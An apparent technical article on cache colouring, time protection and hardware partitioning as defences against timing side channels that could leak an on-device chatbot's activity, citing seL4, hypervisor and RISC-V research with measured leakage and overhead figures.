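A cache's number of ways is the number of blocks each set can hold. A 2 MB, 16-way cache with 4 KB pages has 2,048 KB ÷ (16 × 4 KB) = 32 colours, so a program with half the colours gets 1 MB of cache. A typical 32 KB, 8-way L1 cache has only one colour, so the kernel has to clear it instead of dividing it.

Many Intel processors have a last-level cache made of several slices, which can all share one set of colours. *Towards Predictable Real-Time Performance on Multi-Core Platforms* (2016) describes such a cache with four 2 MB slices and 32 partitions in total.

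Colouring divides the device's main memory as well as its cache. Each colour covers an equal share of the pages, so a program with half the colours can use only half the memory. On an 8 GB device, that leaves 4 GB for the model's weights and everything else in its domain. Llama 3.1 8B needs nearly all of that even at half a byte per weight. Giving the chatbot 24 of the 32 colours would provide 6 GB of memory and 1.5 MB of cache, but would leave 2 GB of memory for all the other software.

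Changing the split later takes a lot of work because the system has to move memory between domains one whole colour at a time. A phone therefore couldn't easily lend the chatbot more memory for a single question, which the TrustZone systems do.

Domains with different colours can't share pages. This stops Flush+Reload on a shared model file or library, but each domain then needs its own copy. Colouring also rules out the 2 MB pages that many systems use to speed up address translation, because each one would contain all 32 colours.

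### Leakage before and after

The Arm chip, already dated in 2019, was an i.MX 6Q with four Cortex-A9 cores and 1 GB of memory. The Intel processor was a Core i7-4770. In most tests, a sending program tried to signal to a receiving program that took turns with it on one core. Deliberate signalling of this kind, called a covert channel, is harder to block than accidental leaks through the same hardware.

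The table gives the average information per signal in thousandths of a bit. Random noise can make a closed channel appear to leak, so the researchers calculated the highest reading that noise alone could plausibly produce, shown in brackets.

| Shared hardware | Arm, before | Arm, after | Intel, before | Intel, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) |
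| L1 instruction cache | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) |
| Address translations | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) |
| Branch targets | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) |
| L2 cache | Not listed | Not listed | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) |

The Intel L2 cache was the only clear failure. The instruction-cache reading was slightly above its limit, but the researchers' tool can't reliably detect leaks below 1. Ge and colleagues traced most of the L2 leak to the prefetcher, which loads data early and keeps a record of past accesses that the kernel couldn't clear. Turning off data prefetching reduced the leak to 6.4, still above the noise limit of 4.1.

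In one test, the victim was an ordinary program, the encryption tool GnuPG, running on a different core of the Intel processor from the attacker. Without protection, the attacker could use Prime+Probe on the last-level cache to see the pattern of a secret key. With colouring, the attacker detected no activity from the victim.

None of these tests used a neural network or language model as the victim, so they don't measure how much of a chatbot's text would still leak. The GnuPG result suggests that colouring should also help against Prime+Probe attacks launched from another core on a tokenizer, because it divides the cache regardless of which program is using it.

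### What it costs

Each protected switch took about 30 microseconds on both processors, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn. Clearing all the caches instead would have taken about 4% of each turn on the Arm chip and 3% on the Intel processor.

Ge and colleagues also ran a set of scientific programs with half the colours, alternating with an idle domain. The average slowdown was 1.1% on the Arm chip and 3.4% on the Intel processor, and the worst was 7.1% and 11.1%, respectively. A language model might lose little from a smaller cache, because the gigabytes of weights it reads for each token wouldn't fit in the full cache either. Losing memory and large pages would probably matter more.

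These figures leave out a bigger drawback. To stop a malicious program from deliberately sending data out, Ge and colleagues assume that only one domain runs at a time, even on a multicore processor. On a phone, every other app would have to stop during the chatbot's turn. To stop only accidental leaks, they allow different domains on different cores, but the threads on one core must still belong to the same domain, or the owner must turn off SMT.

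Time protection also can't hide everything about a model's running time. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, point out that an operating system isn't responsible for delays that a program's own algorithm causes. With fixed turns, a note-taking app couldn't tell how busy the chatbot was, so it couldn't deduce an image's shape from processor time, but anyone who could see when the answer appeared could still measure how long it took.

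### Hypervisors for embedded devices

Some embedded hypervisors give each virtual machine its own processor cores, memory and devices when the system starts. Because no two virtual machines share a core, the hypervisor doesn't need to clear the L1 caches and only has to colour the shared cache. This fixed division suits a robot or factory module with a fixed set of programs from several suppliers, but not a phone whose owner keeps opening different apps.

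Martins and Pinto (2023), in *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, compared four of these hypervisors (Jailhouse, Xen, Bao and a version of seL4) on a board with four Cortex-A53 cores and a 1 MB shared cache. Cache colouring was built into Bao, while Jailhouse and Xen relied on patches or a separate version for it. seL4's colouring code was not yet public.

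Colouring alone slowed programs by up to 20%, partly because it ruled out large pages. When another virtual machine used the cache and memory heavily, the slowdown could reach 60% despite colouring. Martins and Pinto were measuring predictability, not attacks, but an attacker could try to measure such a slowdown. They recommend adding memory throttling, which limits each virtual machine's memory traffic.

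A supplier may be able to use colouring without changing its software. *Towards Predictable Real-Time Performance on Multi-Core Platforms* tested it under Linux's KVM hypervisor on an Intel PC and a small Arm board. On the PC, colouring also worked with a closed-source version of Windows.

### Dividing caches and bandwidth in hardware

Hardware can divide a cache by ways, so that each program can fill only some of the blocks in every set. This avoids colouring's main drawback because a program can still use any part of main memory. Intel's version is mostly limited to server processors.

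Many newer Arm chips have a component called the DynamIQ Shared Unit, which can divide the L3 cache by ways, though Martins and Pinto write that modern Arm processors have lost the cache-locking controls of older ones. Their statement fits the Cortex-A53 they tested. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) evaluates the newer component for software that needs predictable timing. Arm also has an optional extension called MPAM, which labels memory requests so that caches and memory controllers can limit each program's share of space and bandwidth. Chip makers choose which controls to include, so a device's owner can't assume they are present.

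Bandwidth limits are also weaker than cache partitions. Ge and colleagues considered Intel's bandwidth limits too approximate to prevent covert channels. A program may stay within its average share and still cause short delays that another program can measure.

Researchers are also designing caches that would make sharing safer. *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* (2026) compares several designs by how much a victim's activity changes the attacker's timings. In an ordinary cache, the difference was 49 processor cycles for Prime+Probe and 81 for Flush+Reload. The paper's proposed design reduced both to zero while still letting domains share writable memory. MIRAGE, an earlier design, stopped Prime+Probe but not Flush+Reload.

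### Clearing the rest of the processor

The clean results on the old Arm chip don't carry over to current phones. Ge and colleagues had already found that newer Arm cores contain state that no available instruction can clear. The *Time Protection* project page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind this work, states that complete time protection isn't possible on current hardware.

RISC-V is an open processor standard, so researchers can add the missing instruction themselves. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, added one called fence.t to a simple core. They first cleared only the parts known to leak, such as the caches and branch predictors. A small leak remained, partly because the circuit that chooses which cache block to replace also retained traces of past activity.

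They then took the opposite approach and reset everything in the core except the values a program needs to continue. This closed every leak they tested. It used about 2% of processor time at 1,000 switches per second, and the extra circuitry took up less than half a percent of the core.

In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the method to the OpenC910, a faster commercial RISC-V core that runs instructions out of order, as most phone processors do. Their version needed only one new instruction, closed the three leaks they reported and slowed programs by 1.0% on average. Both teams tested their designs on reconfigurable chips running at 50 MHz, not on finished products. According to Trustworthy Systems, a RISC-V working group is considering the instruction for the standard.

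### An unfinished proof

Measurements can miss a leak, so the seL4 researchers also want to prove that none remains. Because a processor's exact sequence of memory accesses is too complex to model, Buckley and colleagues track every address that a domain might use and aim to prove that all stay within that domain's partition. Their model covers one core without SMT and leaves out contention for buses and memory controllers.

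The proof was still in progress in September 2026. Sison (2026) reports in *Where are we with Time Protection?* that the original plan caused more than 685 breakages in seL4's existing proofs, so the team changed its approach.

The team is also working on safe communication between domains, which a chatbot needs to receive prompts from other apps. If two domains share memory, just reading a message can change the cache in a way the sender can detect. Copying the message between separate areas of memory prevents this but adds an overhead of about 19% to 34% per page. The delay would hardly matter for a short prompt, which fits in one page, but a stream of camera images would fill thousands of pages. Reserving colours for shared memory is another option, but Sison notes that typical Arm boards have only 16. The team has now moved to a RISC-V system whose last-level cache can be divided and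 cleared in hardware.

### Memory traffic, GPUs and NPUs

Programs running at the same time compete for main memory even if they have separate parts of the cache. Colouring therefore wouldn't block a covert channel like MC³, which sends its signal through main memory. In 2019, Ge and colleagues knew of no side-channel attack that used this kind of contention and thought one was probably infeasible unless the connection to memory revealed data or addresses. Song and colleagues' 2026 attack on answer length weakens that argument, although the delays it used probably came from both address translation and memory traffic.

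The seL4 measures also apply only to the processor. A GPU or NPU has its own caches, schedulers and working memory, and the kernel can clear only what the manufacturer allows. AMD's optional process-isolation mode and ASGARD's NPU reset clear some of this state, but neither comes with tests showing that it removes every timing leak.

When a chatbot runs on a GPU, time protection could still use colouring and clearing to protect the text lookups that stay on the CPU. But an attacker might learn from the GPU which model is running or how long its answer is.
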